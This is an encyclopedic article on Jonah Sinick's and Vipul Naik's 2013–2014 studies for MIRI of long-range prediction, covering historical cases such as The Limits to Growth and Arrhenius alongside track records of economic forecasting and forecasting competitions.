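# Jonah Sinick's and Vipul Naik's Forecasting Studies for MIRI, 2013–2014

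## What MIRI asked and how the studies were done

In 2013 and 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had two outside researchers look into how well people foresee and plan for the distant future. Jonah Sinick examined historical cases in which someone predicted an event a decade or more ahead and acted on the prediction. Vipul Naik reviewed fields such as economics and weather forecasting, where people can compare old forecasts with what happened, and drew lessons from them for forecasting progress in AI. Both posted their findings on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, as they worked.

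Until recently, MIRI had been called the Singularity Institute and had run rationality training and an annual conference alongside its research. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would now do only research and would favour mathematics aimed at "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that can keep improving itself while holding on to humane values. A minority of the budget would go to strategic research, which covers how technologies will develop and which present-day actions would help. MIRI favoured the mathematics because few people could do strategic research well, MIRI thought it had an edge in the mathematics, and a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI.

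Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, brought in Sinick that June. MIRI had therefore already made the decision that his question to Sinick concerned. Friendly AI mathematics is a very narrow bet on one distant event, and Muehlhauser wanted the best case against bets of that kind.

### An objection borrowed from Scott Aaronson

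The wording came from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. His *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay on physics and free will, includes a digression on "Singulatarians", people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence in perhaps 50 to 200 years. Aaronson wrote that one could accept their timescales and still question what to do. If humanity's greatest problem is to make those machines friendly, but people know so little about AI, he asked, "how on earth should we act on that conclusion?" How could anyone be confident that their actions would not backfire and make an unfriendly AI more likely?

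In conversation, Aaronson's objection turned out to rest on his belief that AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser had thought it didn't depend on when AI would arrive. He asked whether Aaronson would keep the objection if he accepted the forecast in *When Will AI Be Created?*, which MIRI (2013) had posted on its blog on 15 May. Aaronson said he would not. If he gave any significant weight to AI within a few decades, he said, "my views about the most pressing tasks today would almost certainly be different."

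That answer fits what he had written before. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". He argued in part that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. On this view, people don't know what to do largely because the goal is so distant. "Their timescales" in the essay ran to 200 years, so a reader could accept them and still think of AI as very remote. Aaronson has since dropped the long timelines. He wrote in *On being wrong about AI* in 2023 that he should have considered more seriously that AI might transform civilisation within a decade, and that he had placed the burden of proof only on the people who predicted dramatic change.

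Muehlhauser kept the objection even though Aaronson, its supposed author, did not hold it. He reworded it: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how can anyone know now what to do about it? He told Sinick that this was not exactly Aaronson's point. He wanted Sinick's help to "steel-man" it, or build its strongest version, and he would then write whatever reply seemed reasonable. When Sinick (2013) introduced the project on LessWrong, in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a reader called this the "fog of the future" objection and gave it as their reason for not taking MIRI more seriously.

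### The argument step by step

The email exchange that Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) later made public, also under the title *Can we know what to do about AI?*, opens on 15 June 2013 with the argument in compressed form. Spelled out, with one premise that Muehlhauser left implicit, it runs:

1. It is very hard to push a specific distant event in a good direction through a highly targeted action taken today. Muehlhauser labelled this claim P. The action may have no lasting effect, may miss its mark, or may backfire.
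2. The creation of AI decades from now is a specific distant event, and Friendly AI mathematics is a highly targeted action. (This is the implicit premise.)
3. So the mathematics is less likely to do good than its supporters hope.
4. Broad interventions, such as better decision-making institutions or the spread of clearer reasoning, improve the odds of handling future crises in general. If P is true, they may be all that anyone can usefully do from this distance.

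Muehlhauser worded the last two steps cautiously, saying that P "would weigh against" the targeted approach and "might" favour the broad one. The caution is warranted because P concerns only targeted actions. A reformed institution can also decay before the crisis arrives, so the fourth step needs separate evidence that broad interventions remain more effective over decades.

Readers disagreed about how much success a targeted action needs to be worthwhile. The "fog of the future" reader said they might reconsider if MIRI could show with high confidence that its research would cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 1%. Another commenter thought this bar far too high and compared it with asteroid tracking, which cost around $100 million and removed, on a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At the same price per unit of risk, removing nine percentage points would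 be worth about $9 trillion. So targeted research can be worth paying for even if P is true, as long as "very hard" doesn't mean hopeless. Of the three kinds of failure, only backfiring would change this, because it reduces the expected effect and could make it negative, while the other two only waste the money.

At the outset, Sinick expected MIRI's mathematical research to do some good on balance, but not enough to compete with the best alternatives.

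### What historical cases could show

Muehlhauser was interested in abstract arguments for P but more interested in historical evidence. One clear success at steering an event decades away would show that P has exceptions, and several might show what successful planners had in common. The listed cases could not be used to estimate a success rate. An early commenter on Sinick's introduction pointed out that many of them are famous because somebody was prescient or influential, which makes the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless". The commenter added that differences between the successes and the failures could still be informative. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and replied that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures.

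The commenter was right about the ratio, and the way Muehlhauser chose cases made the problem worse. Three of the first four he proposed came from a paragraph he had cut from a draft paper, which gave them as examples of people reasoning usefully about the future. When the fourth, the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, looked like a failure to Sinick, Muehlhauser suggested finding cases that seemed more likely in advance to have been successes. Failures among cases chosen for their apparent success are fair evidence for P, but successes among them show only that such planning sometimes works.

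The studies faced two further difficulties from the start. First, whether an action helped depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Muehlhauser referred Sinick to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's writing on how hard such counterfactual history is. Second, a case must resemble AI in the ways that matter. Sinick doubted that Californian building codes did, because frequent earthquakes give planners a record to work from, whereas AI would be unprecedented. He was also unsure whether the choice of Constantinople as an easily defended Roman capital was still relevant after so long. The reader who had suggested that case replied that its age should not matter if the question is whether humans can carry out such plans at all.

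### Shallow investigations and a promise to publish

Muehlhauser and Sinick drew up the list of cases together. Each case had to involve people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and used the prediction to guide what they did. The public list had eleven entries, from Svante Arrhenius's 1896 work on carbon dioxide and climate to long-term research on computer security, and Sinick asked LessWrong readers to suggest more. Most cases were to get a shallow investigation, with at most a few hours of reading, to decide whether they deserved deeper study.

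The timestamps on Sinick's emails give some idea of how shallow the investigations were. On 22 June he sent his impressions of Arrhenius at 12:37, of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety at 13:35, and of the physicist Leo Szilard's secret patent at 14:12. On 1 July he sent his verdict on China's one-child policy and, sixteen minutes later, his verdict on Cold War education programmes. He may have done the reading earlier, and he labelled many of these judgments as surface impressions. They are good enough for sorting cases into promising and unpromising, but not for much more. Muehlhauser acted as a check on them. When Sinick declared the case of *The Limits to Growth* finished before reading the book, Muehlhauser asked whether its analysis had in fact been wrong, and Sinick's view changed a good deal once he had read it.

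Between 10 and 27 July 2013, Sinick posted five reports on LessWrong, four on individual cases and one on Nate Silver's book about prediction, *The Signal and the Noise*. The emails end on 14 August with a short series of messages in which he closed the remaining items, admitting that he had not looked into several of them.

On 4 September MIRI published a summary together with the whole exchange, lightly edited. It had committed to this in advance, following a similar exchange about insecticide-treated nets that Sinick had published with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Without that commitment, MIRI could have kept quiet about an unwelcome answer to an objection against itself. The full exchange also includes first impressions that Sinick later abandoned, which a polished report would have left out.

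By the time of the summary, the question had widened from P to how effectively humans can plan for future decades and which factors predict success or failure. MIRI said it was publishing after only a few cases to get feedback before continuing, and that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

### Naik's posts

Naik was involved before he had a study of his own. On 17 June 2013, Sinick passed on Naik's point about *The Limits to Growth* that a model's early accuracy is weak evidence for its bold predictions about the far future if its predictions for the first few years were modest. Naik added that most models are designed to do well at first, so a model deserves more trust if its predictions get better over time.

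Naik's own posts ran from April to July 2014. Sinick had asked whether people can act usefully on a distant prediction, and Naik addressed another part of Muehlhauser's problem by asking how good predictions are. He described the work as looking at forecasting in different domains, and said MIRI was interested in applying it to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities.

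Some of the posts mention a link to MIRI and others do not. Naik begins his review of past evaluations of forecasting by noting that he wrote it in relation to his work for MIRI but that MIRI had not formally vetted it. He also presents his closing post of advice as part of his forecasting work for MIRI. In *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, dated 22 April, Naik (2014) gives only his own wish to understand how valuable forecasting is as his reason for writing. The opening of *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain* does not mention MIRI. Naik does refer back to his posts on particular domains in the closing post, so it is reasonable to treat them as parts of one project, though not as MIRI's views. He called the research behind the domain posts rather superficial and recommended them only as starting points.

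### Some terms from forecasting

The *forecast horizon* is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns. Naik, in *Different time horizons for forecasting*, argued that different horizons call for different methods. To forecast tomorrow, forecasters can often assume that things will stay as they are, or ask people what they intend to do. Slightly further out, formal models do best. Weather models, for example, beat the seasonal average for about ten days, after which the average is generally more accurate. In the medium term, over which governments overhaul health care and cities build transport systems, forecasters have to rely on general knowledge of the field. In the long term, dates become too vague to be useful, so forecasters can only describe plausible futures, to prepare for them or to make them more or less likely. Sinick's question concerns the long term, but most of the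 forecasts that anyone has scored are short-term.

LessWrong's *Forecasting and Prediction* defines a *calibrated* forecaster as one for whom events given an X% chance happen X% of the time. For example, if a forecaster gives each of twenty events an 80% chance and about sixteen happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only eleven happen, the forecaster is overconfident, which is the most common error. Measuring calibration requires many numerical forecasts. It hardly figures in Sinick's cases because a single historical figure who made one large prediction doesn't provide enough of them.

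Tetlock took the labels *hedgehog* and *fox* from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog forecasts by applying one favoured idea as widely as possible. To predict a country's future, a hedgehog might reason from its birth rate alone, while a fox would also consider its debts, neighbours and politics, and would probably be less sure of the answer. Sinick used the hedgehog label to criticise one of his historical figures, and Naik drew on Tetlock's results in his review. Neither had read *Expert Political Judgment*, the book in which Tetlock reported those results. Sinick had it on his reading list from the beginning but had not read it by the time the emails ended, and Naik relied on summaries and an article Tetlock had written with Dan Gardner.

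## Sinick's historical cases of planning decades ahead

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* is a 1972 book about what happens if population and industry keep growing. Four researchers wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and industrialists, and based it on a computer model of the world. It sold 12 million copies, and many people remember it as a failed prophecy of doom. Muehlhauser asked Sinick whether its projections had been roughly right so far and whether anyone had acted on them.

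In his emails with Muehlhauser, Sinick first noted that the oldest author, Donella Meadows, was about 31 when the book came out, and that two of the four had not finished their doctorates. He also thought they had overlooked substitution, in which people find cheaper replacements as a scarce resource's price rises. On 22 June he called the project "a priori doomed to failure" and said the investigation was complete. He also drew a lesson for MIRI, whose staff were similarly young and inexperienced.

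Muehlhauser answered that unless he and Sinick knew where the analysis had failed, they could only guess whether age and prestige predict accuracy. He asked whether the authors had really missed substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Sinick skimmed a synopsis of the authors' 30-year update, found its evidence weak and apparently cherry-picked, and put the case aside. He then read most of the original book and on 7 July reported a very different impression.

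*The Limits to Growth* had discussed substitution at length. It argued that even with unlimited resources, growing use would produce growing pollution, and that the cost of removing pollution rises steeply as the amount left approaches zero, so pollution alone could cause a collapse. In his *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* (2013), Sinick praised the book for qualifying its claims carefully and concluded that both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented it. He suspected that its reputation had suffered from its association with people such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had said in the late 1960s that "the end" would come within fifteen years.

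Sinick's quick method, which relied on credentials and second-hand accounts, gave the wrong answer in a case he later checked properly. He dropped several other cases on the same kind of evidence.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) concluded that if current trends in population, industry, pollution, food and resource use continued unchanged, growth would hit its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book gave exponential growth as the reason the decline would be sudden. For example, a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 30 covers only half of it on day 29, so an owner who waits until then has one day left to act.

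Sinick thought the authors made very few strong claims, if any. That is a little generous, because although they called their model imperfect and unfinished, they also wrote that they did not expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions much.

Several researchers have since compared scenarios from the model, called World3, with what happened. Each scenario rests on different assumptions, and in the "standard run", which assumes no major change of course, the world economy collapses. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run best, and he found the same in 2012 (Nebel 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*). Sinick knew of the first comparison but gave it little weight, since past trends need not continue.

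Later work supports him. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios with newer data, and the standard run was no longer among the two that fitted best. In both of those, food and industrial production stop growing within about a decade and then decline, but only one of the declines amounts to a collapse. Nebel refitted World3 to recent data and again got a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This is weaker evidence for a collapse than it may seem, because the refitted model keeps the structure that produced the original one. All these data come from the years of growth, and the scenarios differ most after growth ends.

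The book's hundred-year forecast period ends in 2072. Sinick was right that nobody had disproved its main claim, but the claim also remains unproven. He found only theoretical discussion of remedies in the book. He planned to look for people who had tried to turn its ideas into policy, but the emails end without any examples.

### Arrhenius and the warming climate

In the 1890s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a change in atmospheric carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. According to the Zinn Education Project, he spent a year on it and did between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations by hand. NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius* explains that he treated the climate as an energy budget and included the effects of both carbon dioxide and water vapour.

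He found that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. In modern notation:

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S is the *climate sensitivity*, the warming from one doubling once the climate has settled. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. At 560 parts per million, C / C₀ is 2 and log₂ 2 is 1, so the warming is exactly S. Another doubling, to 1,120, adds S again. At 420, a level passed in the early 2020s, C / C₀ is 1.5 and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58, so the eventual warming is a little over half of S.

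In 1896 Arrhenius put S at 5 to 6°C, which was a very good result for the time but nearly twice the current best estimate. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put S at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Muehlhauser, in his cut paragraph, credited Arrhenius with coming within 2°C, which is slightly too generous. Sinick remarked that scientists still use the same equation, which is true of its logarithmic form but not of Arrhenius's value for S.

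Arrhenius was much worse at predicting what people would do. He expected significant warming to take about 3,000 years because he did not foresee how fast people would burn fossil fuels (History of Information, *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global Warming*). He also looked forward to the warming, which he thought would bring larger harvests and nicer weather (Grist, *Happy birthday papa climate change*).

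Sinick pointed out that if people had believed Arrhenius, they might have burned more coal for the good of humanity and would probably have done harm. This is the backfiring that Muehlhauser had in mind in claim P, and it would have happened even though Arrhenius's physics was sound. Sinick therefore counted the case against the usefulness of predicting the far future, though he also called it a striking example of a controversial prediction, made many decades ahead, that came true. He was unsure how confident Arrhenius could reasonably have been, because the physicist Knut Ångström had a rival model in which extra carbon dioxide caused no warming.

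However, the harm was hypothetical. Most people ignored the prediction, and Arrhenius had no reason to campaign against warming that he expected to be pleasant and very slow.

### The 1975 reactor safety study

WASH-1400 was a study of the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants, directed by Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine. In his cut paragraph, Muehlhauser credited the study with predicting several details of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed.

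Sinick looked mainly at its headline number. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013) he reported that Rasmussen's team had predicted one accident damaging a reactor's core per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. By the time of Three Mile Island, plants had run for only about 500. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident by then was

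1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

A commenter thought the worldwide total was about 1,000 to 1,500 reactor-years, which would raise the chance to between 5% and 7%. On either figure, the accident counts against the estimate. If the true rate had been one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of an accident within 500 would have been about 39%, some sixteen times what the estimate implied. But a single accident can't establish a rate, and Sinick acknowledged that it might have been a fluke.

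He cautioned that the team had worked from reactor designs that did not include the Three Mile Island type. They studied two plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, and Surry's reactors came from a different manufacturer than Three Mile Island's. Applying the 1-in-20,000 figure to Three Mile Island therefore requires extrapolation.

Sinick also suggested that if the Chernobyl disaster had the same cause as the Three Mile Island accident, it would show that the earlier accident was not a fluke. Commenters replied that the causes were different. Chernobyl's operators were running an experiment on a Soviet reactor that had no containment building.

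Sinick wrote that other scientists soon found major flaws in the study and that it became obsolete. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the commission did disavow the study's executive summary after heavy criticism, but the Three Mile Island accident then saved the study from irrelevance. An official review group had said that the study greatly understated its margins of error, but an industry report cited in *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study's predictions with experience, disputed the word "greatly".

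None of this settles whether the study anticipated the details of Three Mile Island, and Sinick did not check that claim directly. But he gave the study's length as a reason to discount it. In 21 volumes, a reader who knows what happened can find something that fits. He suspected this was true of the study's mention of tidal waves, which seemed to anticipate the 2011 disaster in Japan. He set the case aside because many people already worried about reactors, the subject was very specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions, whereas MIRI needed a few large ones.

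### Norbert Wiener on automation

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In a 1960 paper he warned that people might program machines in ways that caused unintended destruction too quickly for anyone to intervene. MIRI worried about much the same thing, but Sinick found the warning too vague to score. He turned to Wiener's earlier prediction that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a depression that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

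Wiener did act on this one. In a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, he wrote that he had tried repeatedly to make contact because the consequences seemed so great (Wiener 1949). Reuther was more responsive than earlier union leaders, but the joint planning Wiener hoped for never happened.

In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), Sinick judged Wiener's prediction naive, at least in hindsight. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, but unemployment was about 6% when Wiener wrote and about 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had ignored how markets adjust, and borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, thirty units make ten of each. If a machine then halves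 the labour needed for a hot dog, some workers move to making buns, and the same thirty units make fifteen of each.

Sinick thought Wiener had trusted one argument that felt strong when he should have weighed many weaker ones from different fields. In the emails, Sinick called Wiener a "hedgehog" and wrote that the case supported Tetlock's view that hedgehogs predict badly.

A LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, challenged this. Sinick had relied mainly on a paper summarising Wiener's views. Dai had read Wiener's own writings and found that the prediction applied to a world in which machines could already do any job that a person of average ability can do. Nobody had built such machines by 2013, so events had not refuted Wiener. The hot-dog example would not hold in that world either, since a machine that makes hot dogs more cheaply than a person would also make the buns more cheaply. Dai also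 found no passage in which Wiener gave a date.

The argument resumed under *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), the LessWrong copy of MIRI's summary. It repeated Sinick's remark that Wiener hadn't updated much in response to incoming evidence, and Dai asked what evidence he meant. Sinick admitted that he had given no justification, could not remember what he had been thinking of, and "may not have had good reasons" for the remark. His best guess was that he had relied on a general belief that people rarely seek out other views. He maintained that it made little difference, because either Wiener was wrong due to a bad method or he wasn't wrong at all, and neither would show that people can't make predictions about AI.

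That is a fair defence of the conclusion about AI, but if Wiener was not wrong, Sinick can't use him as an example of a hedgehog predicting badly.

Wiener's letter to Reuther supports Sinick's view better than the evidence Sinick gave. In it, Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in about ten to twenty years, so by 1969 at the latest. American unemployment was under 4% that year. Wiener did give a date, then, and he was wrong, probably because he expected the machines too soon, as Dai suggested.

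The longer-run question is open again. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, August 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers since generative AI came into wide use. This somewhat resembles Wiener's expectation that machines would devalue the "simpler and more routine decisions" first, but overall unemployment stayed below 5% in 2025, which is nothing like a depression.

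### What Sinick took from Nate Silver

Sinick took much of his idea of good forecasting from *The Signal and the Noise*, and he knew Tetlock's study second-hand through the book. His *Some highlights from Nate Silver’s “The Signal and the Noise”* (2013) lists points from it chapter by chapter. The points he put first are about overconfidence, models that fit past data too closely, and the value of looking at a question from several angles. For example, averaging experts' forecasts improves on the typical expert by about 15 to 20%.

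The chapters on weather and earthquakes affected Sinick's view of MIRI's question most directly. Meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and average the results. Sinick had not expected this to work, and its success made him more hopeful about predicting events several decades away. A simple statistical law relates the frequency of large earthquakes to that of small ones, and researchers who tried to improve on it generally did worse.

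The hope that weather forecasting offers doesn't carry over well to forecasting advanced AI. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, as Sinick acknowledged, and correct their models accordingly. Someone predicting in 2013 when advanced AI would arrive could expect no such correction for years.

Sinick also notes that a prediction can prove false because people act on it, as when health officials warn of an epidemic and people take measures that prevent it. This complicates scoring old warnings, because one that worked can look like a false alarm.

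### The cases he dropped or never reached

Sinick gave up on four other listed cases after a brief look:

- **Leo Szilard's secret patent.** Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction from the Nazis. Sinick thought the danger was obvious and the Nazis were already in power, so this took little foresight. Katja Grace later studied the case in much more depth.
- **China's one-child policy.** Sinick guessed that it had done more harm than good, but he couldn't be confident even about that. Fertility had already fallen from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, so it was unclear how much of the later decline to credit to the policy.
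- **Cold War education programmes.** They were probably good for humanity, but he saw no way to connect them to the outcome of the Cold War.
- **The Ford Foundation in India.** The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that a think tank set up by the foundation shaped India's successful response to its 1991 economic crisis. Sinick asked Pritchett for papers on this, and Pritchett knew of none. Another researcher did not reply.

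The loss of the Indian case matters because it is the kind of evidence that the last step of Muehlhauser's argument lacked. By Pritchett's account, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, then influenced most of the key decision-makers, with a benefit in the trillions of dollars. That is close to what supporters of broad interventions hope for.

Sinick also looked through a LessWrong history of scientists who had worried about the uses of their work. Many had kept discoveries with military uses secret. He thought secrecy would achieve little now, because there are so many researchers that someone else would soon make the same discovery. Others had campaigned against weapons that were already an imminent threat.

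Sinick never examined long-term computer security research or deliberate efforts to produce revolutionary technologies, both of which were among the eleven listed cases. For the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set safety rules for recombinant DNA, he read only the Wikipedia article and its references. This gap is especially unfortunate because the participants tried to make a new technology safe before it had caused a disaster. MIRI's summary named further cases that nobody had yet investigated, including Eric Drexler's predictions about nanotechnology, the Green Revolution in farming and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*.

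### A sample of famous cases

Carl Shulman objected in a comment that the cases on Muehlhauser and Sinick's list were selected for their fame. Another reader compared such a list to picking out ten coin flips that came up heads and marvelling at the result. Sinick asked Shulman what selection effect he was assuming.

Sinick reasonably defended the project as more than a simple tally, since he did look for reasons why people had been right or wrong. But comparing successful planners with unsuccessful ones requires some of each, and the cases he wrote up include hardly any planners. Arrhenius did not campaign, *The Limits to Growth* recommended no specific policies, and Rasmussen's team was estimating the risk from reactors that already existed. Only Wiener tried to change a distant outcome, mostly by contacting union leaders.

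A commenter on MIRI's summary suggested choosing a field and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance by taking the first hundred studies that a database search returns. This would remove the bias towards famous cases and allow a meaningful success rate for predictions. Testing claim P, though, would require searching for plans that people carried out, because predictions that nobody acted on are not evidence of whether acting early works.

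## Naik's review of forecasts that were later scored

The commenter who wanted a count of every long-term prediction in one field was asking for a track record, and Naik looked for ones that already existed. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, which he posted in May 2014, covers surveys of economists, contests between statistical methods, Tetlock's study of political experts, and a consultancy's check of old technology forecasts. These sources largely avoid Sinick's problem with famous cases, because somebody collected the forecasts in bulk and counted the misses along with the hits, but their forecast horizons are short.

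### How to judge a record

*Accuracy* is how close forecasts come to what happens. A common measure is the mean squared error, which counts a miss of two points as four times as bad as a miss of one.

*Bias* is a tendency to miss in one direction. The simplest check is to average the errors and see whether they cancel out, but errors can cancel out and still follow a pattern. Economists therefore fit a line to past forecasts and outcomes:

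outcome = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts are unbiased, a is 0 and b is 1, apart from chance variation. Suppose the fit for an economist's growth forecasts gives a = 1 and b = 0.5. When she predicted 4% growth, the economy grew by 3% on average, and when she predicted 0%, it grew by 1%. Her forecasts tend to be too high when they are above 2% and too low when they are below it. If they average 2%, her errors average zero and the simple check doesn't detect the problem. Theil's correction can improve her next forecast by putting it through the equation, so that 4% becomes 3%. This helps only if her habits stay the same, and estimates of a and b from a short record may mostly reflect chance.

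A forecaster can be unbiased and still useless. Someone who predicts the long-run average every year makes errors that cancel out over time, but never warns of an unusual year.

*Efficiency* is a stricter standard. If forecasters used all the information they had, nothing known at the time should predict their errors. Researchers test this one piece of information at a time, for instance by checking whether last quarter's unemployment predicts this quarter's errors. A reader asked Naik how he could know that economists use everything available. He replied that efficiency is hard to demonstrate conclusively, but specific kinds of inefficiency are easy to rule out. Forecasts reported as efficient have therefore passed the tests that were tried.

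### Surveys of economists

Several organisations regularly ask economists to forecast growth, inflation and similar figures, and publish the average as a consensus forecast. Most of the research that Naik reviewed uses four of these surveys:

| Survey | Started | Coverage | Frequency | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston Survey | 1946 | United States | Twice a year | 6 and 12 months, some longer |
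| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | United States | Quarterly | Six quarters, some longer |
| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | 1976 | United States | Monthly | To the end of next year |
| Consensus Forecasts | 1989 | 85 countries | Monthly | 24 months |

Naik tabulated twelve papers published between 1978 and 2009. The early ones found bias, though one covered only three forecasters. Another, from 1981, found that inflation forecasts in the Livingston Survey looked more like extrapolations from past inflation than rational use of the evidence. In 1990 Michael Keane and David Runkle pointed out flaws in the methods behind such results. They found that individual economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters appeared rational, though they could not establish this conclusively. Two studies, from 1990 and 1991, found no bias in the Blue Chip survey's consensus, but the later one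 found bias in some individual forecasters. Roy Batchelor reported in 2001 that Consensus Forecasts did better than those of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and that adding those institutions' forecasts to the consensus did not improve it.

Naik concluded that for well-understood economies such as the American one, the consensus forecast is "not notably biased or inefficient". He attributed its errors to poor data and shocks. He thought the consensus might be more biased for less well-understood economies, and a 2009 paper in his table found persistent bias for some countries. He called the evidence on individual forecasters murky, but thought it suggested that some were biased.

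One explanation for why professionals keep making biased forecasts is *rational bias*, the idea that forecasters gain by publishing something other than their best guess. Suppose fifty economists all think 2.5% growth is most likely, and the press praises only whoever comes closest. If all fifty forecast 2.5%, each gets a fiftieth of the credit. An economist who forecasts 1% instead gets all of it whenever growth falls below 1.75%. If the chance of that is 10%, forecasting 1% brings five times as much credit on average as forecasting 2.5% with everyone else. Naik compares this to product differentiation, where a firm makes something a little different from what its rivals sell.

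Two of the empirical papers in Naik's table count against the theory of rational bias. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann found in 1996 that forecasters were biased in the directions typical of bad forecasters, which seems unlikely to help their reputations. Batchelor found in 2007 that some forecasters were persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic, and that existing models of rational bias didn't seem to explain this. Ordinary stubbornness might explain it.

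### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 4%, and the economy grows by 3%. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the mean squared error is 2. The average of the three forecasts is 2.33, which misses by 0.67 and has a squared error of only 0.44. The gain comes from disagreement:

squared error of the average = mean squared error − variance of the forecasts

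Here the variance is 1.56, and 2 − 1.56 = 0.44. Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't do worse on this measure than the forecasters do on average. In this example it beats all three, because two guessed too low and one too high.

If the forecasts had been 1%, 2% and 2.5%, the average would have been 1.83%, further from the actual figure than two of the three. Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters make separately, and when nobody expects a recession, almost all of their error is shared.

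Readers of Naik's post criticized it on roughly this point. One asked whether people aren't "mostly concerned with predicting catastrophe", and compared the consensus to a weather forecast that works except for typhoons and floods. Another answered that it is still useful to know whether interest rates are rising or the job market is improving. The reply was that shocks do disproportionate damage, so anyone who relies on the forecasts has to plan for rare but massive failures. Naik accepted that missing shocks is a flaw, and added that if a few shocks explain most of the error, the implications differ from those of forecasts that are wrong "in all sorts of small ways".

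His distinction is sound, but later research found both kinds of failure. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), by Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally knew that a recession year would be different from other years, but they underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. They also missed strong booms.

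In 2015, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found a subtler, systematic error in the American survey data that Naik thought showed little inefficiency. When the average inflation forecast rose, inflation tended to exceed even the new forecast. The consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough, so its latest revision predicted its next error. Averaging may cause some of this. If each economist has seen different evidence, each reasonably revises their forecast a little, and the average also moves only a little, although all the evidence together would justify a larger revision. Naik's claim about bias in the American consensus holds up better than his claim about efficiency.

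### Contests between methods

The Makridakis competitions, started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, test forecasting methods, while surveys test forecasters. The organisers take a large number of *time series*, such as a company's monthly sales, hide the most recent values, and use each method to predict them from the earlier ones. Naik's review covers three rounds. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. The second used only 29, but it ran in real time and included five human forecasters. The third, published in 2000, used 3,003 series and 24 methods.

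According to the organisers, complicated methods did not necessarily beat simple ones in any of the three, and combinations of methods beat their component methods on average. The ranking also depended on the measure of accuracy and the forecast horizon, so it is hard to name a best method. Simple methods can do well because a flexible method can fit the random variation in a short series as well as its trend, and then project that variation into the future.

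Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples and underlie modern AI, hardly featured in the competitions. Only one neural-network researcher entered the third, and did poorly. A follow-up contest for neural networks used 111 time series. Its organisers found that the best entries roughly matched the best established methods but needed far more computing. Many other entries did considerably worse than simple methods. Naik nevertheless thought it "quite possible" that neural networks would outperform other methods if someone reran the competition in a few years.

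Naik's 2014 guess proved half right in 2018, when Makridakis and his colleagues ran a fourth competition, with 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. His entry was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that benchmark.

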